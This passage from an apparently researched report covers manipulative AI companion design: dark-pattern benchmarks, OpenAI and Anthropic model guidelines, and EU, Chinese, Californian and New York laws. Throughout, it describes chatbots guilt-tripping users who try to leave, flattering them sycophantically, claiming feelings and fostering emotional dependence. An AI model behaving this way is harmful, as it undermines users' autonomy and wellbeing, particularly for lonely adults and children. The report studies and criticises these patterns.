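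The case for break reminders is weaker. A reminder every three hours never reaches someone who chats for two hours and fifty minutes each night. Anne, who sometimes spent six to eight hours a day on Character.AI, would see it perhaps twice on those days. Reminders that the chatbot isn't human may also be redundant. The woman who felt less lonely when her companion described a business trip knew that the trip was invented. A break reminder might still help people who have lost track of time, but it would help more if the persona didn't then ask them to stay.

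Limits on claimed feelings address the sympathy that users feel for a program that says it will be lonely. The month-long British trial by Kirk and colleagues gives these limits some support, because relationship-seeking models increased attachment without a detectable gain in wellbeing. But the researchers varied simulated emotion together with humour, interest in the user and other traits, so the trial can't show what removing claimed feelings alone would do. The coldest persona isn't necessarily the safest either, since saying goodbye to the coldest model more often left people feeling worse.

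DarkBench, a benchmark that Kran and colleagues published in 2025, compares models on these traits. Its 660 prompts cover six dark patterns, including sycophancy, claims to human qualities, and "user retention" (attempts to create a sense of friendship). The researchers tested 14 models and found a dark pattern in 48% of replies on average. Sycophancy was the rarest pattern, at 13%. In a different test described earlier, a plain assistant agreed with the user's stated view more than 70% of the time. A sycophancy score therefore depends heavily on the prompts and on what researchers count as sycophancy.

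INTIMA, by Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025), uses 368 prompts based on the ways people write about AI companions. It scores whether a reply strengthens companionship or sets a boundary, for example by directing the user to other people. All the models tested strengthened companionship much more often than they set boundaries. That isn't always a fault, since a kind reply to a lonely person may do both or neither.

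A benchmark of single prompts will miss how a persona responds when the user says goodnight after 40 messages. It also measures the model's replies, not their effect on the user. In the hidden-aim experiment by Shen and colleagues, scores for manipulative tactics were almost unrelated to how much people's beliefs changed. Benchmarks are therefore most useful for catching an update that suddenly makes a model clingier, and less useful as evidence that a model is safe.

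Other tools would protect users during the conversation. *AI Watchdog* studies interfaces in which a separate agent looks for manipulative patterns in a chatbot's replies. It also notes that researchers developed cognitive forcing for one-off decisions and seem not to have tested it against manipulation over many turns. A pause before the user replies to a chatbot's "Do you have to go?" might work well, but the evidence from ingredient choices doesn't show whether it would.

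### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is a public document describing how the company intends its models to behave. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also describes it as a shared framework for training and evaluation. Actual behaviour can differ from the spec. The Decoder reported that a version published before GPT-4.5 called for models to be "a firm sounding board" rather than a source of constant praise, but the flattering GPT-4o update followed in April 2025.

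In October 2025, OpenAI added a section to its guidelines for models about respecting users' ties to the real world. Under it, models should support people's connections with others, even when a user regards the assistant as a companion, and avoid language that encourages isolation or emotional reliance. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Flags Emotional Reliance On ChatGPT As A Safety Risk* reports that the company also began training ChatGPT to recognise when someone treats it as a main source of emotional support and to encourage contact with real people.

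OpenAI has published some evidence of compliance. In its October 2025 post on sensitive conversations, automated tests rated 97% of the new model's replies in difficult conversations about emotional reliance as compliant, up from 50% for the previous GPT-5 model. Human experts found 42% fewer undesired replies than from GPT-4o. That is a far smaller improvement than in the automated tests, where failures fell from 50% to 3%, though the two comparisons use different older models. OpenAI also wrote the definitions, chose the conversations and graded the results. In *Some thoughts on human-AI relationships*, Joanne Jang of OpenAI had promised that the company would run more tests of emotional impact and share what it learned. The most helpful next step would be for outsiders to run such tests on ordinary conversations.

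Anthropic published a new constitution for Claude in January 2026. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic rewrites Claude's guiding principles* that the company was moving away from a simple list of principles towards teaching the model how to think. Under Askell and Carlsmith's *Claude's constitution*, reliance is acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone who asks for code may not want to learn programming, so Claude can simply write it. If someone depends on Claude for emotional support, Claude should provide it but also help the person find other sources of support. Claude is also meant to be engaging only in the way that a trusted friend is, and to protect people's ability to reason for themselves.

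This standard is close to the definition of autonomy used here, but a model has to guess what the user would endorse. *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes one firmer rule, which forbids Claude to deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, even while it plays another character. *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article* describes the legal scholar's objections that Anthropic's guidelines are brief and abstract, and that the constitution avoids addressing possible conflicts between Claude's loyalty to the company and its users' trust. One of his examples is a user who asks Claude to compare itself with competitors.

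The largest body of evidence on Claude's behaviour is the 1.5 million conversations that Sharma and colleagues analysed. It dates from December 2025, a month before the new constitution, so it can serve as a baseline. Repeating the analysis on newer models would be a fair test of whether the constitution has changed Claude's behaviour.

### The European Union and China

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act has banned some manipulative AI since February 2025. The ban covers subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques that materially distort people's behaviour, whether that is the system's objective or only its effect. It applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a choice they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A second ban covers systems that exploit a person's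 age, disability or social or economic situation. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The bedtime plea probably falls below this threshold. The woman may lose half an hour of sleep, which is hardly significant harm, and one could argue over whether a guilt trip impairs an informed decision. A companion that threatens suicide when a vulnerable user tries to leave is much more likely to meet it. The threshold is harder to apply to small harms to millions of people, although these may add up to more. The best-known European penalty against a companion app came under data protection law instead. Italy's data protection authority fined Replika's developer €5 million in 2025.

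Article 14 of the EU AI Act is unusual in naming automation bias, the tendency to over-rely on a system's output. It requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that a person can oversee them effectively and remain aware of this tendency. The EU had planned to apply this from August 2026, but an amending law postponed it to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products already covered by EU safety rules, such as medical devices.

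Even then, awareness is a low bar, since both Skitka's students and the physicians in Pakistan knew that the advice could be wrong. A company could satisfy the wording by showing a training slide, without ever measuring how many errors its reviewers catch. Meeting notes like the manager's would not normally count as high-risk. Ibrahim and colleagues argue that regulators can't apply rules on over-reliance without precise measures of when it occurs, and the two shares described above would be reasonable measures to start with.

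China's rules on human-like AI services, which took effect on 15 July 2026, come closest to regulating how an AI persona responds when a user tries to leave. The draft that the Cyberspace Administration of China released in December 2025 barred providers from making it a design goal to replace social contact, control users' psychology or induce dependence. It also required them to remind users after two hours of continuous use and to let them leave emotional companionship services easily and without obstruction. These duties would cover adults as well as children. They leave open how an inspector would prove a design goal when the tactic came from training and not from a written plan, as often happens.

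### California and New York

California's first companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires a notice that the chatbot isn't human wherever a reasonable person might be misled, and a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts (LegiScan, *Bill Text*, 2025). Operators must also remind users they know are minors, at least every three hours, to take a break. The law does not address manipulation. An earlier version, which a California Assembly committee analysed, would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent chatbots from giving unpredictable rewards or encouraging more use, but the legislature dropped that clause.

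A second law, SB 1119 or "Adam's Law", is much more specific. Governor Newsom signed it on 10 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces the text, under which operators must take reasonable measures to stop a companion chatbot from doing any of the following with a child:

- discouraging breaks or suggesting that the child needs to return frequently
- claiming to be conscious, human or capable of emotion
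- encouraging the child to rely on it for emotional support
- using praise or flattery out of proportion to the context
- presenting purchases as necessary to maintain the relationship

(GovBuddy's short summary above the text describes the required risk assessment as annual. The law actually requires one before the release of a new or substantially modified chatbot, so even here it pays to read the source.)

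At least one of these rules would cover a chatbot that pleads loneliness to a 15-year-old. It is less clear whether they would cover "One more thing before you go", although that tactic was more effective in the experiments with adults. The law also defines a dark pattern as a design choice that substantially impairs "user autonomy, decisionmaking, or choice". That definition could cover almost everything in the study of farewells, but the law bans dark patterns only in the design of the safety features and controls.

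In *Adam's Law*, Eichen and Leong (2026) expect the definition of a companion chatbot to cover some general-purpose chatbots, because it depends on what a system can do, not how a company markets it. Companies must determine each user's age or give everyone the child protections. Independent audits begin by 2029, but companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, probably including many that make specialist companion apps, are exempt until 2032.

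Adam's Law also seems to leave a six-month gap in California's rules for companion chatbots. It deletes SB 243's duties towards known minors when it takes effect on 1 January 2027, but most of its new duties start on 1 July. Going by the text alone, no California companion-chatbot rule will require break reminders for children between those dates.

New York has taken a similar approach with two laws. The first, Article 47 of the General Business Law, took effect in November 2025 and covers users of all ages. According to The Indian Express' *How New York’s proposed law restricts AI chatbot interaction with children*, its main requirements are a protocol for signs of suicidal thoughts and a notice that the user is not communicating with a human, given at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours. Governor Hochul signed the second law, Article 48, on 28 October 2026. It bans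 a list of features for minors. According to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026), its definition extends well beyond products sold as companions.

| | SB 243 (California) | Adam's Law (California) | Article 47 (New York) | Article 48 (New York) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | January 2026 | January 2027, most duties July 2027 | November 2025 | January 2027 |
| Whom it protects | Everyone, with more for known minors | Children | Everyone | Children |
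| Time limits or reminders | Every three hours for known minors | One hour per session and two per day, unless a parent changes it | Every three hours | None among the main bans |
| Claimed feelings | No rule | Reasonable measures to prevent them | No rule | Banned |
| Flattery | No rule | Reasonable measures against excessive flattery | No rule | Banned |
| Main penalty | Private suits for at least $1,000 per violation | Up to $15,000 per affected child, and private suits for actual harm | Up to $15,000 a day | Up to $25,000 per violation |

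Crowell & Moring's *New York Attorney General Establishes First-of-its-Kind AI Enforcement Unit* (2026) gives June 2027 as the start of Article 48's ban, while several other summaries give 1 January.

Article 48 also bans emotional appeals, expressions of the chatbot's own opinions, and the use of personal disclosures that a child made more than 12 hours earlier. It doesn't define flattery, so a chatbot might break the law through ordinary teaching praise, such as telling a pupil "well done, that was a hard one". In Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum raises the same difficulty about where ordinary responsiveness ends. The 12-hour rule is easier to apply, but it could stop a chatbot from remembering that a child is grieving.

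Other states have also passed laws. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found twelve such laws by September. All require providers to tell users they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for self-harm. Several also ban chatbots from posing as mental health professionals, and Colorado extends this ban to dietitians and lawyers. These bans are among the few American rules that deal with over-trust, but they cover only false claims to expertise. A chatbot can also lead users to over-trust it by confidently giving wrong medical advice without claiming to be a doctor.

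The strictest American rules protect children, while most of the experiments on farewells, attachment and hidden aims studied adults. Protecting children first makes sense, and a ban on companions that tell children they love them needs little experimental support. But an adult who struggles to stop using a companion gets a notice every three hours in New York and usually has less protection than that in California.

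### Enforcement so far

State attorneys general have begun to act, mostly without using the new laws. Forty-two of them wrote to 13 companies asking for clear warnings about sycophantic and delusional replies, according to the New York Attorney General's Office's *Attorney General James and Bipartisan Coalition Urge Big Tech Companies*. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight states sued it in October, alleging that ChatGPT had hurt children and deceived adults. Legal 500's *NYAG’s New ASSET Unit Signals Increasing AI-Related Enforcement Activity From States* (2026) reports that such suits generally rely on broader consumer protection law. The suits may succeed, but they won't show how a court would interpret a ban on flattery. On 17 November, New York announced a unit to enforce its AI laws, and it was still hiring lawyers for the unit later that month.

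Technology companies have also tried to write state safety rules that exempt some of their key products, according to *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (McQue, 2026). These exemptions matter because many people who seek emotional support from AI use a general assistant. In Congress, the GUARD Act would ban companions that simulate relationships with minors. In June, it was waiting for a vote in the full Senate, according to *States Step in Where Congress Stalls on AI Safeguards for Kids* (Tulfo and Liu, 2026).

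Character.AI planned to auction its companion chatbot platform on 1 December 2026, together with the private chats of more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. A buyer could learn from those chats which users are lonely and what has persuaded them to stay. Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns*, 2026). Adam's Law will ban operators from selling children's personal information gathered through a companion chatbot, but only from 1 July 2027, seven months after the planned auction.
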